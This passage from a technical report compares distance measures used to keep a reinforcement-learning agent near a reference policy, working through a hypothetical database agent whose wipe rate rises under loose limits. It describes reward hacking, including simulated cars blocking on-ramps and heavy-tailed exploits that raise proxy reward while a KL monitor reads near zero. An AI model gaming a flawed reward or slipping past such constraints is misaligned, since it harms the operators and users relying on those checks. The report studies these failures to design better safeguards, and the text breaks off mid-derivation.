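# Choosing how to measure an AI agent's distance from reference behavior

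## Staying near a reference policy: the setting and the choices to make

In reinforcement learning, an AI agent observes a situation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward, and training shifts its behavior toward whatever earns more reward over time. Developers use this method to teach robots to walk, and to turn language models that only predict text into assistants and into agents that operate software on their own. The reward nearly always leaves out something the designers care about, and a capable agent may find ways of earning it that they never wanted. One common safeguard is to keep the agent close to a reference policy (also called a base policy, prior, or SFT policy), which is behavior that people already know and accept, such as a human demonstrator's or an earlier model's. This requires a way to measure distance from the reference policy, and the available measures can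 give values that differ by several orders of magnitude for the same change in behavior.

A state is the situation the agent faces at a given moment, and a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent's policy is the one being trained or examined, as distinct from the reference policy. A trajectory, or episode, is the full sequence of states and actions in one run, and its horizon is the number of steps. An outcome is the state of the world that a trajectory brings about, or any feature of that state.

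One more term takes a formula. The occupancy measure of a policy is the share of time it spends in each state, or in each pair of state and action. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use a definition equivalent to

$$\mu_\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t}\,\Pr_{\pi}(s_t=s,\ a_t=a)$$

where the discount γ, a number below 1, makes later steps count for less and the factor in front makes the shares add up to one. A policy's average reward depends on nothing else: multiply the reward of each state-action pair by its share of the time, and add up.

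Suppose an agent administers a company's database. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps, and at each step the agent issues one command, such as running a query, rebuilding an index, restoring a backup, or deleting a table. The reference policy is a model trained on the records of human administrators, and it wipes the data in one episode in a million. (The numbers are invented for easy arithmetic.) If a wipe is equally likely at every step, the chance is about one in a billion per command. A firm that ran 10,000 episodes a day under the reference policy would lose a database roughly every hundred days. With an agent a thousand times more likely to wipe the data, it would lose ten a day. What matters is whether the data still exist at the end of the episode. Occupancy instead measures how much of the episode the agent spends in each state, so a wipe at step 500 counts for half the episode, while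 a wipe at the last step counts for almost nothing.

### Why designers lean on the reference

The reward an agent optimizes is a proxy for what its designers want. Laidlaw and colleagues give an example from a traffic simulator, in which a few autonomous cars help regulate a larger number of human drivers. The true objective is short commutes. When people drive normally, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. But when the researchers rewarded average speed alone, the autonomous cars learned to block the highway on-ramps, which sped up highway traffic and left the cars on the ramps stuck. On the true objective, the policy that imitated human driving scored about −2,280, and the agent trained on average speed scored about −57,380.

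This is reward hacking, in which an agent gains proxy reward while doing worse by the designers' real aim. Laidlaw and colleagues define it relative to the reference policy. They call a proxy reasonable if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits, and hacking occurs when an agent that optimizes such a proxy ends up with less true reward than the reference policy had. The proxy need not correlate with the true reward in situations the reference policy never reaches. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, as the agent did, so the correlation had no bearing on that behavior.

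The argument for language models is much the same. Developers train a model to predict text, fine-tune it on demonstrations of good answers, and then apply reinforcement learning, often using a reward model, a second network trained on human comparisons to score answers. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives the statistical reason for a penalty at this stage, which is to keep the policy near the region where the reward model had training data. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), most implementations as of 2026 still include such a penalty, and the reference is usually the instruction-tuned model but sometimes an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning.

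However, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that a model imitating a trusted person has to give some probability, in unfamiliar situations, to acts that person would never take, because it doesn't know enough to exclude them. The database wipe could easily be such an act. The reference policy could do it once in a million episodes even if no human administrator ever had.

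*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the usual penalty for moving away from the reference policy as a "last-resort hedge", which limits how far a policy can move in pursuit of a bad proxy reward but does not improve the proxy. It also notes that some recent large-scale training runs drop the penalty and still improve at reasoning. *Ring-Zero* (2026) reports the opposite at a trillion parameters, where removing the penalty made the model's outputs collapse in variety and then its reward crash. Both findings are mostly about whether training runs smoothly and scores well, which is little evidence about an event that happens once in a million episodes.

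### A price on distance, or a limit

Write $\tilde J(\pi)$ for the average proxy reward of the agent's policy π, $\pi_0$ for the reference policy, and D for the chosen distance between them. Designers use two forms. The penalty form sets a price β on each unit of distance:

$$\max_\pi\ \tilde J(\pi) - \beta\, D(\pi,\pi_0)$$

The budget form sets a limit ε:

$$\max_\pi\ \tilde J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad D(\pi,\pi_0)\le\varepsilon$$

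In language-model training D is usually the reverse KL divergence. It is the average, over what the agent does, of the logarithm of how many times likelier the agent made it than the reference would have. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. If the agent wipes the database in every episode, and the reference does so in one in a million, the divergence over episodes is at least ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats. ("Distance" is loose talk here. KL changes when the two policies swap places, which no true distance does.)

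In theory, the penalized and budgeted forms are nearly interchangeable. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) proves that every solution of the penalized problem also solves a budgeted problem whose limit is the divergence that solution reached, and that every budget has a matching penalty weight. In a closely related lemma, *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) shows that this weight is zero when the budget exceeds the divergence of the unconstrained optimum, and generally infinite when the budget is zero.

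They differ when nobody knows the size of the reward in advance, which is the normal situation. Zhao derives a closed form for the best policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies each option's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where r is the option's reward, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Suppose a database episode is one choice between wiping and not wiping, and a flaw in the proxy gives a wipe Δ more reward than ordinary work. For example, the reward might penalize error reports, and an empty database produces none. The optimal policy's odds of a wipe are then $e^{\Delta/\beta}$ times the reference odds. At β = 1 the optimal agent behaves as follows.

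| Extra proxy reward for a wipe | Share of episodes with a wipe |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 5 | 0.015% |
| 10 | 2.2% |
| 13.8 | 50% |
| 20 | 99.8% |

Raising β to 2 would bring the last row back down to 2.2%, but a designer who did not foresee a flaw worth 20 would have had no reason to raise it. A budget in nats stops the agent at the same point no matter how large Δ becomes.

Cohen and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained a language model to play a teacher and rewarded it when a simulated student's replies had a positive tone. With a constant penalty per token, the agent would eventually find a strategy whose reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty heavy enough to prevent that kept it from learning anything. So they built a network whose total divergence could not exceed a set limit, which was 10 or 20 nats for a transcript of 256 tokens. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges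 in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) also offers evidence of this. It describes training a model against a weak automated judge at penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1, and a stronger judge found similar reward hacking at all of them. Heavier weights might have reduced the hacking, or might only have kept the model from learning.

A halfway option, which *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) describes as common, is to adjust β during training so that the divergence stays near a target. This works like a soft budget, since the agent can still exceed the target before β has adjusted enough.

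### A fixed reference and the previous iterate

Much of the reinforcement learning literature limits KL for a different reason, and the overlapping terms can cause confusion. In *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), which introduced TRPO, each update maximizes an estimated improvement subject to a limit on the KL between the new policy and the one immediately before it. The estimate uses data collected by the old policy, so it is reliable only for policies close to that one, and limiting each step keeps training stable. The new policy then becomes the anchor for the next update, so the anchor moves with the agent. *QUATRO* (2026) calls this moving anchor the "reference policy".

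PPO, the widely used successor to TRPO, replaces the limit with clipping. Once an update has made a good action, say, 20% more likely, raising its probability further does not improve the objective. Rane, Tyagi and Manry (2026) stress in *OR Else* that clipping bounds neither the KL divergence nor the cumulative drift. Language-model training often combines clipping relative to the current policy with a penalty for moving away from the frozen initial model.

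Only a frozen reference limits harm, because distance from it accumulates across updates. Suppose each update doubles the database agent's wipe rate, so that fifteen updates raise it from one in a million to 3.3%. Measured over whole episodes, each new policy is at most 0.0065 nat from the one before it, so a limit of 0.01 nat per update allows all fifteen. The final policy is 0.31 nat from the frozen reference. A total budget of 0.1 nat from that reference would have stopped the increase at about 1.2%, which is still a terrible wipe rate.

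Some recent methods fall between anchoring to the initial model and anchoring to the current policy, so anyone judging a safety claim should ask which anchor it relies on. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, penalize KL to both and show that this amounts to a single penalty toward a blend of the two. On a helpfulness task, their variant reached a reward of 9.52, against 9.07 for ordinary PPO, and an automated judge preferred its answers 58.5% of the time. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses "reference resets", which periodically replace the reference with the latest policy, and finds that they work better than simply relaxing the penalty. These methods improve measured quality, but resets are less cautious because each one makes whatever the agent has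 just learned, including bad habits, part of the new reference.

### The choices that remain

After choosing a fixed reference and one of the two forms, a designer still has to define D. In the table, P is the agent's probability distribution and Q is the reference policy's, both over whatever the designer decides to compare.

| Distance | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | $\sum P\ln(P/Q)$ | Average log-ratio of agent to reference, over what the agent does |
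| Forward KL | $\sum Q\ln(Q/P)$ | Average log-ratio of reference to agent, over what the reference does |
| Total variation | $\tfrac12\sum\lvert P-Q\rvert$ | Largest difference in probability for any event |
| Chi-squared | $\sum Q\,(P/Q-1)^2$ | Squared relative difference, averaged over what the reference does |
| Maximum ratio | $\max P/Q$ | How many times likelier any event has become |
| Wasserstein | $\min \mathbb{E}[d(x,y)]$, with x drawn from P, y from Q, and the minimum over all ways of pairing them | Least average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other |

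The measures in the table differ most in how heavily they penalize rare acts. If the agent's wipe rate rises from one in a million to one in a thousand and nothing else changes, total variation is 0.001 and reverse KL is 0.006 nat, and either would pass for noise on a training dashboard. Chi-squared is about 1, and the maximum ratio is 1,000.

KL is asymmetric, so its direction is a separate choice. Reverse KL grows when the agent does things the reference policy would not do, and forward KL grows when the agent stops doing things the reference policy would do.

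Another choice is whether P and Q describe single commands, whole trajectories, or the states where the agent spends its time. A cap of 0.01 nat per command can add up to 10 nats over 1,000 commands. A series of commands that each look ordinary can also leave the database in a condition the reference policy never produces. Comparing states would detect this, but comparing actions may not.

The measures in every row except the last don't account for how similar two actions are, so deleting one stale record is as far from deleting the whole database as it is from a harmless query. A Wasserstein distance can reflect these differences, but only if someone supplies the ground metric d, a judgment of how far apart any two actions, states or behaviors are.

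Whichever distance the designer picks, they must still estimate it from samples, set a numerical limit, and check that the limit protects the outcome. This check is hard when the harm is rare. A trial of 10,000 database episodes under the reference policy will almost certainly contain no wipe, and an agent ten times as dangerous would complete the same trial without a wipe about nine times in ten.

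## Deciding how heavily rare harmful acts must be punished

A trial run will rarely reveal that a one-in-a-million harm has become ten times likelier, so the limit on distance has to prevent it, and some measures do this far better than others. A total variation limit of 0.1 still allows the database agent to wipe the data in a tenth of its episodes, while a limit of 0.1 on the logarithm of the maximum ratio allows the rate to rise only from 1 to about 1.1 episodes per million. The measures also differ in which harms they can limit, and a KL limit cannot restrict some harms however tight it is.

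### From trajectories to outcomes

Let P and Q be the agent's and the reference policy's distributions over whole trajectories. Designers care about outcomes, such as whether the data survive, and the data-processing inequality connects the two. For any outcome Y that depends on the policy only through the trajectory,

$$D(P_Y, Q_Y) \le D(P, Q)$$

Total variation, KL in both directions, chi-squared and the maximum ratio all obey this. (A Wasserstein distance does so only under conditions on the ground metric.) For KL, the reason is a chain rule that splits the divergence in two:

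$$\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q) = \mathrm{KL}(P_Y\|Q_Y) + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim P_Y}\big[\mathrm{KL}(P(\cdot|y)\,\|\,Q(\cdot|y))\big]$$

The last term is an average of KL divergences, which are never negative, so the outcomes can't be further apart than the trajectories.

A limit on trajectories therefore limits every outcome, including outcomes nobody had in mind when choosing the limit and outcomes that occur after the episode ends. If some customers leave after a wipe, for example, the agent influenced their decision only through its actions, so the same limit covers their leaving.

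The inequality holds in only one direction, because very different trajectories can lead to the same outcome. If the agent types its queries in capitals and the reference policy uses lower case, the database ends up in the same condition, but the trajectories hardly overlap and the agent has used up its allowance on letter case. The inequality also requires a limit on the distance over the whole trajectory. The final condition of the database depends on all 1,000 commands together, so a limit on the average distance per command does not carry over to it in the same way.

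### What each measure limits

Each trajectory has a harm C ≥ 0. For a data wipe, C could be 1 if the data are gone and 0 otherwise, or the cost in dollars. We want to know how far the agent's average harm can exceed the reference policy's.

For total variation, suppose that C never exceeds some maximum M. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_P[C]-\mathbb{E}_Q[C]=\sum (P-Q)\,C \;\le\; M\sum_{P>Q}(P-Q) = M\cdot \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

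This limits bounded harms and no others. How rare the harm was under the reference policy makes no difference to the permitted increase.

For reverse KL, take a single event with probability q under the reference policy and p under the agent's. The data-processing inequality, with "did it happen or not" as the outcome, gives

$$p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}\;\le\;\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$$

Harms that come in degrees need a different inequality, due to Donsker and Varadhan, which holds for any λ above zero:

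$$\mathbb{E}_P[C]\le\frac{1}{\lambda}\Big(\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)+\ln\mathbb{E}_Q\big[e^{\lambda C}\big]\Big)$$

The KL-divergence bound on expected harm is useful only if the average of $e^{\lambda C}$ under the reference policy is finite for some $\lambda > 0$, where $C$ is the amount of harm. This requires the probability of very large harms under that policy to fall at least exponentially with their size.

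For chi-squared, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_P[C]-\mathbb{E}_Q[C]=\sum Q\Big(\frac{P}{Q}-1\Big)\big(C-\mathbb{E}_Q[C]\big)\le\sqrt{\chi^2(P\|Q)\cdot\mathrm{Var}_Q(C)}$$

so this measure limits any harm with a finite variance under the reference policy. The maximum ratio needs no assumption about the harm. If no trajectory is more than R times likelier than before, then $\mathbb{E}_P[C]\le R\,\mathbb{E}_Q[C]$ for every C.

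The table shows these bounds for the wipe, with each measure limited to 0.1. The last column repeats the calculation for a reference policy that is a thousand times safer.

| Limit of 0.1 on | Highest wipe rate if the reference wipes once in a million episodes | Highest wipe rate if it wipes once in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 10% | 10% |
| Reverse KL | 1.2% | 0.68% |
| Chi-squared | 0.03% | 0.001% |
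| Logarithm of the maximum ratio | 1.1 in a million | 1.1 in a billion |

For the firm that runs 10,000 episodes a day, the rates in the middle column amount to 1,000 lost databases a day under total variation, about 120 under KL and three under chi-squared. Under the maximum ratio, the firm loses one database every 90 days, compared with one every 100 days under the reference policy. An agent can reach each of these rates by making all the reference policy's database-wiping episodes more likely by one factor and all its other episodes less likely by another.

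The last column matters to anyone hoping to make an agent safer by improving the reference. Under KL, making the reference a thousand times less likely to wipe cuts the permitted wipe rate by less than half, because it adds only 6.9 to the logarithm. Only the maximum ratio lowers the permitted rate by the same factor of a thousand.

A value of 0.1 means something different on each scale, and a designer could compensate with a tighter KL limit. But holding the wipe rate to ten in a million takes a KL limit of about 0.000014 nat over the whole episode. Cohen and colleagues gave their teaching agent budgets of 10 and 20 nats. At 10 nats, a one-in-a-million event can rise to 76%, and 20 nats is enough to make it certain, which takes only 13.8. Budgets of that size do restrain events that are far less likely. If the reference gives an event probability $e^{-1000}$, a budget of 10 nats holds it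 to about 1%.

### What an optimizing agent does with its allowance

These rates are worst cases, and an agent approaches them only if the proxy reward favors the harm. Under a total-variation limit, such an agent reaches the worst case. Cohen and colleagues prove that when an agent maximizes reward subject to this limit, only reward-optimal actions become more likely than under the reference. Moving one percentage point of probability adds 0.01 to the distance wherever the probability goes, so the agent maximizes reward by moving all of it to the action with the highest reward. If that action is wiping the database, an agent with a limit of 0.1 replaces its least rewarding tenth of episodes with wipes. The theorem holds even if the reference policy is a perfect copy of a trustworthy person.

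They prefer KL because an outcome that is impossible under the reference stays impossible for the agent whenever the KL is finite. This is an advantage over total variation, but a limited one because, as they argue themselves, a learned imitator seldom gives anything a probability of exactly zero.

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, an agent that keeps to a maximum ratio by design (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). It ranks possible actions by expected reward, keeps the top fraction f of the reference distribution, and picks among those actions at random in proportion to their reference probabilities. Each action it keeps is 1/f times as likely as under the reference policy, so the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/f times the reference policy's, whatever the harm is. That limit is 10 times for f = 0.1 and 100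 times for f = 0.01.

Taylor also showed that no other agent with the same guarantee earns more expected reward. If an agent makes some action more than 1/f times as likely as the reference does, it breaks the guarantee for a harm that only that action causes. To keep the guarantee against every conceivable harm, an agent must therefore respect the cap on every action. A quantilizer earns the most expected reward under that cap because it gives the best actions as much probability as the cap allows and the rest none.

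A quantilizer over whole database episodes with f = 0.1 has a KL divergence of exactly ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, from the reference, and it wipes the data in at most one episode in 100,000. Another agent with the same KL divergence could wipe the data in 20% of episodes, so KL alone can't distinguish the two.

For text, a simple approximation is to draw N answers from the reference policy and keep the one with the highest reward. The chance that a harmful answer is among the N draws is at most N times its reference probability, so this method also limits the maximum ratio. This method is harder to use for an agent that acts on a live database, because drawing ten episodes means running all ten, including any that wipe the database. The agent would need a simulator, or would have to write out the whole plan before executing any of it.

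Applying the quantilizer to each command separately weakens its guarantee. Suppose a wipe requires a particular run of 20 commands, each of which the reference picks with probability one half when its turn comes. The reference completes the run about once in a million tries. A quantilizer with f = 0.5 at every command can double each of those probabilities to 1, and then it wipes the data every time. If the same quantilizer were applied once to the whole run, it would wipe the data at most about twice in a million tries. The factor 1/f multiplies over steps, so to stay within a factor of 10 over 1,000 commands, no command may become more than 0.23% more likely. The original factor does hold over repeated steps when harms add up and no step changes what the next one faces, but commands can change the database that later commands act on. MIRI likewise reports that ordinary quantilizers do badly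 in repeated games.

The guarantee also depends on what the proxy reward leaves out. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, splits the true reward into a recorded part, which the agent optimizes, and an unrecorded part, on which the demonstrators lose at most k on average. If the unrecorded part is never positive, so the proxy never underrates an action, a quantilizer's average true reward is at least its average recorded reward minus k/f. If the unrecorded part can be as high as c, the guarantee falls by a further (1 − f)c/f, because a quantilizer may keep the demonstrators' rare disasters and drop the unrecorded benefits that made up for them. With k = 1, c = 1 and f = 0.1, the possible loss rises from 10 to 19. If the unrecorded part has no upper limit, only plain imitation has any guarantee.

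Carey points out a problem for continuous actions as well. A robot controller that outputs one exact value for each joint puts all its probability on a single point, where a smooth reference puts none. The maximum ratio between the two probabilities is then infinite, so there is no lower bound on the true reward. Any method that adds imitation and optimization together and then picks the single best action has this problem.

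Carey tested quantilizers in three games, with mixed results. Each game had a faulty proxy reward, such as how far a hopping robot leaned forward when the real aim was to travel. The quantilizers, which were networks trained to copy the best-scoring fraction of human games, beat the reinforcement learning agents on the true objective in all three. In the hopping game, copying the top 1% also clearly beat imitating all the human games. In the other two, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than this plain imitation, including in pinball, the only game where the theory's guarantee applied. A network trained on a few hundred pinball games only approximates a quantilizer, so the pinball result is a weak test of the theorem but a fair test of the method as people would use it.

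### Penalties that grow too slowly

jessicata (2016), in *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective*, puts KL and the maximum ratio on a single scale. (The name is Taylor's on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers.) The scale is the Rényi divergence of order α:

$$D_\alpha(P\|Q)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\left[\left(\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\right)^{\alpha-1}\right]$$

The Rényi divergence $D_\alpha$ becomes reverse KL as α approaches 1. At α = 2 it equals ln(1 + χ²), and as α approaches infinity it becomes the logarithm of the maximum ratio of the agent's probability to the reference probability. With a penalty on $D_1$, the best agent follows the exponential formula for KL given earlier. With a penalty on $D_\infty$, the best agent is a quantilizer, and the weight of the penalty determines the fraction f.

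Raising α without otherwise changing the penalty does not prevent rare harms when the reward has a large flaw. Suppose an agent always wipes the database and otherwise copies the reference policy's wiping episodes. Every trajectory it produces is 1,000,000 times as likely under the agent as under the reference policy, so its Rényi divergence is 13.8 at every order. If the penalty is 1 point of reward per unit of divergence, a flaw that gives a wipe 20 extra points outweighs the penalty however large α is. The next table shows the best agent's behavior in this case, with two measures that leave out the logarithm for comparison.

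| Penalty, at a price of 1 per unit | Share of episodes with a wipe |
|---|---|
| Total variation | 100% |
| Reverse KL | 99.8% |
| Logarithm of the maximum ratio | 100% |
| Chi-squared | 0.0011% |
| Maximum ratio itself | 0.0001% |

Chi-squared grows with the square of the wipe rate, so the best agent settles at 11 wipes per million episodes. Under a penalty on the maximum ratio, the agent stays at the reference rate until the flaw is worth a million points. Under a penalty on the logarithm of that ratio, it goes straight from the reference rate to wiping every time once the flaw is worth more than 13.8 points. The logarithm therefore does little harm in a budget, where it only changes the number used to state the limit, but in a penalty it penalizes extreme behavior too little. The rough equivalence of penalties and budgets that holds for KL does not hold for the logarithm of the maximum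 ratio.

### When the reward has a heavy tail

All of this treats a wipe as one event with a fixed reward. If the size of the reward varies and has no ceiling, KL can fail in a worse way, which is the subject of *Catastrophic Goodhart*. The name refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper writes the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error. It calls a distribution heavy-tailed if large values become rare more slowly than any exponential would have it, that is, if

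$$\lim_{x\to\infty}e^{tx}\Pr(X>x)=\infty\quad\text{for every } t>0$$

Financial returns are a familiar example.

The first theorem concerns a reference whose reward is heavy-tailed with a finite average. For any target M and any ε above zero, however small, some other distribution has an average reward above M and a KL divergence below ε. The proof constructs it:

1. Pick a high threshold t.
2. Raise the probability of exceeding t to c/t, for some fixed c, by making everything above t likelier in equal proportion.
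3. Scale down everything below t to make room.

Moving a share c/t of the probability to values above t raises the average by about c or more. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) × ln(1/Pr(X > t)), where Pr(X > t) is the reference probability of exceeding t. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence shrinks toward zero as t rises.

Suppose the database agent earns reward for disk space it frees, and that under the reference policy the chance of freeing more than t gigabytes is 1/t², for t of at least 1. The average is 2 gigabytes. Episodes that free more than 10,000 gigabytes mostly do it by deleting live tables, and they happen once in 100 million episodes, or about once in 27 years for this firm. When such an episode does happen, it frees 20,000 gigabytes on average. Now raise its probability to 0.001. The average reward goes from 2 to about 22,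 at a cost of

$$0.001\ln\frac{0.001}{0.00000001}+0.999\ln 0.999\approx 0.0105\ \text{nat}$$

The firm now loses live tables ten times a day, and a KL monitor measures a divergence of about 0.01 nats over the whole episode. A higher threshold gives the same reward with an even smaller divergence.

| Threshold (GB) | Reference probability of exceeding it | Agent's probability | Average reward | KL (nats) |
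|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 | 22 | 0.0105 |
| 1 million | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 22 | 0.00015 |
| 100 million | 1 in 10 quadrillion | 1 in 10 million | 22 | 0.000002 |

No real disk is that large, so the lower rows are idealized. The paper acknowledges the same limitation for language models, which have finitely many possible outputs and so cannot have a truly heavy tail. In practice, what matters is whether the tail looks heavy out to values large enough to be worth pursuing.

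With the same reward, a limit of 0.01 on the logarithm of the maximum ratio keeps the average at or below 2.02. Chi-squared is a borderline case because a 1/t² tail has infinite variance, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives no bound. Still, with chi-squared held to 0.01, the agent would need rewards of around $e^{20,000}$ to reach an average of 22. If the tail is 1/t³, the variance is finite, and the same chi-squared limit keeps the rise in the average below 0.09. A KL limit still gives no bound in that case.

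The paper extends the theorem from reward distributions to policies in settings where each action has a determinate effect and the reward depends only on the final state, as when a language model writes an answer. The extension uses the chain rule above. Reweighting every trajectory by a factor that depends only on its reward makes the last term zero, so the trajectory distributions are no further apart than the reward distributions.

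With a light tail, by contrast, a small KL allows only a small rise in the average, and the rise vanishes as the KL does. In the catastrophic case, the true utility has a light tail but the error gives the proxy a heavy one. Some policies very close to the reference in KL then earn unlimited proxy reward while being no more useful than the reference. *Catastrophic Goodhart* notes that these policies are only one family among many good solutions, and that training under a fixed penalty will more likely let both the reward and the KL grow. Under a fixed cap on KL, it predicts that true utility will end up near that of the reference, because an agent that has reached the cap gains more proxy reward by making its hacks more extreme than by improving its ordinary answers.

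A quantilizer can have the same problem. The paper also studies an agent that draws from the reference policy until the proxy reward exceeds a threshold, which is what a quantilizer does when f is small. If the errors are independent and their tail is heavy enough compared with the utility's, the average true utility of the selected actions falls back to the reference average as the threshold rises. The cap on harm still holds, but the agent has become ten or a hundred times more dangerous with no gain in average true utility. If the errors are independent with light enough tails, and true utility has no upper limit, average true utility grows without bound as the threshold rises.

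The reassuring results here assume that the size of the error is independent of the quality of the answer. The paper doubts that this holds in practice and gives a counterexample in a footnote. True utility follows a standard normal distribution. The error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 where utility lies between −1 and 1, and is zero elsewhere. The errors are therefore light-tailed and average zero at every level of utility, yet nearly all the very high scores go to answers of middling quality, because only those answers have any error. As the score threshold rises, the footnote gives the limit of average true utility as 0. A direct calculation gives 1, because the better middling answers need a smaller error to pass the threshold. With either limit, average true utility stops growing.

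To find out which kind of tail real reward models have, the researchers tested two open ones, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Each model scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and the larger one also scored 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The scores looked roughly normal, except that the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for token sequences with unusually high reward. The best one was so improbable that a policy producing it 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats from the chat model, with an average reward less than 0.03 higher, so a KL limit would easily stop that hack.

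This result is encouraging about the two models tested, which score short texts. It is weaker evidence about the errors themselves, since only the scores are observable, and no evidence about agents rewarded for money earned or disk space freed. It also doesn't explain why Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that optimizing hard against small reward models lowers true quality. *Catastrophic Goodhart* attributes this to errors that depend on quality, and concludes that the KL term alone can't explain why current training works.

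A designer can also leave the distance measure unchanged and cap the reward, since a bounded reward has no heavy tail. But when the true stakes are heavy-tailed, a capped reward no longer distinguishes large losses from extreme ones. A stock-trading agent with clipped rewards receives the same penalty for losing everything as for losing slightly more than the clipping threshold.

### What stricter measures prevent

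The maximum ratio looks best on every count so far, but it limits useful acts as tightly as harmful ones. jessicata gives the example of an AI that can solve Sudoku puzzles, but not in the way a human does. Developers train a reference model to imitate how a human fills in the grid. Because the AI can't reproduce the human's method, the imitation rarely solves the puzzle. An agent held to a maximum ratio will rarely solve it either, although it is able to. An agent under a looser measure solves the puzzle, but nothing keeps its method close to the human one.

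Suppose a database repair would greatly improve the service, but the reference policy makes it in only one episode in 10,000. With a limit of 0.1 on each measure, the agent could make the repair in 10% of episodes under total variation, 2.3% under KL, 0.3% under chi-squared, and 0.011% under the logarithm of the maximum ratio. The last limit keeps the agent safe but nearly useless, because the agent can make the repair barely more often than the reference policy does.

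A fairer comparison requires the agent to be equally useful under each limit. Suppose the designers want the agent to make the repair in half of all episodes, and set each limit just high enough to allow that. The table shows the highest wipe rate each limit then permits.

| Measure | Limit that allows the repair in half of episodes | Wipe rate the limit permits |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.5 | 50% |
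| Reverse KL | 3.9 nats | 33% |
| Chi-squared | 2,500 | 5% |
| Maximum ratio | 5,000 | 0.5% |

The measures rank in the same order as before, so the stricter ones are better even at equal usefulness. But 0.5% still means 50 lost databases a day if the reward favors those losses. Under any of these measures, a limit that allows one rare act to become 5,000 times more likely also allows the same increase for any rarer act. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge a related drawback, which is that keeping an agent near human behavior could limit what a superhuman agent achieves.

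How much this matters depends on how far the reference is from what the designers want. If good behavior occurs in one reference episode in ten, a maximum ratio of 10 allows it in every episode and raises a one-in-a-million harm to at most one in 100,000. If good behavior is as rare as the harm, any limit loose enough to make it common would also let the harm become common, so it would be better to improve the reference first with more demonstrations of the repair. If the designers can name a harm, they can block it without using a distance, for example by giving the agent a login without permission to delete tables.

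## Choosing between forward and reverse KL

The KL limits worked out so far all apply to reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$, which puts the agent's distribution P first. Forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$, puts the reference's distribution Q first.

Either direction of KL can be tiny while the other is infinite, so a designer who picks the wrong one may end up with no protection.

Most papers on language models use the names "forward KL" and "reverse KL" as above, but the terminology varies. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) calls forward KL just "KL" and also uses the older terms M-projection (forward) and I-projection (reverse). *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses the usual names but calls forward KL "zero-forcing", a term most authors keep for reverse KL, which forces the agent's probability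 to zero wherever the reference's is zero. According to *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026), the standard penalty in GRPO, a popular training method for language models, gives the value of reverse KL, but its gradient updates the model as forward KL would. Checking which policy comes first in the formula is safer than relying on the name.

### What each direction forbids

Reverse KL is infinite if the agent ever performs an act that the reference never does, because that act contributes P ln(P/0), where P is the agent's probability of performing it. An act that the agent has given up contributes nothing. Forward KL is infinite if the agent gives up any act that the reference performs, while an act that only the agent performs adds no term of its own.

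| Change in the agent | Reverse KL (nats) | Forward KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Wipes the data in 1% of episodes; the reference does so once in a million | 0.082 | 0.010 |
| Wipes the data in 1% of episodes; the reference never does | infinite | 0.010 |
| Drops half of the reference's habits (by probability) and does the rest twice as often | 0.69 (ln 2) | infinite |

The forward KL in the first two rows is about −ln 0.99. It comes entirely from the other episodes becoming 1% rarer, so it makes almost no difference whether the reference wipes the data occasionally or never. More generally, if a share p of an agent's episodes contain something the reference never does, and the agent otherwise copies the reference, its forward KL is −ln(1 − p).

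Forward KL is a poor limit on rare harm. A limit of 0.1 nat allows the wipe rate to reach 9.5%, compared with 1.2% for the same limit on reverse KL and 10% for a total variation limit of 0.1. The forward KL figure stays at 9.5% even if the reference is a thousand times safer.

Forward KL also fails when rewards have no upper limit, even if the reference distribution has a light tail. Suppose the disk space the reference frees per episode follows an exponential distribution, which is light-tailed, with an average of 1 gigabyte. The reference then frees more than 1,000 gigabytes with probability $e^{-1000}$. If an agent does so in 1% of episodes and otherwise matches the reference, its average rises to about 11 gigabytes, but its forward KL is only 0.010 nat, while its reverse KL is 9.9 nats.

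### The best policy under each penalty

The report has so far used the formula for the best policy under a reverse KL penalty without deriving it. The problem is to choose P so as to maximize the average reward r minus β times the divergence, subject to the probabilities adding up to one. With a multiplier λ for that constraint, setting the derivative with respect to each P to zero gives

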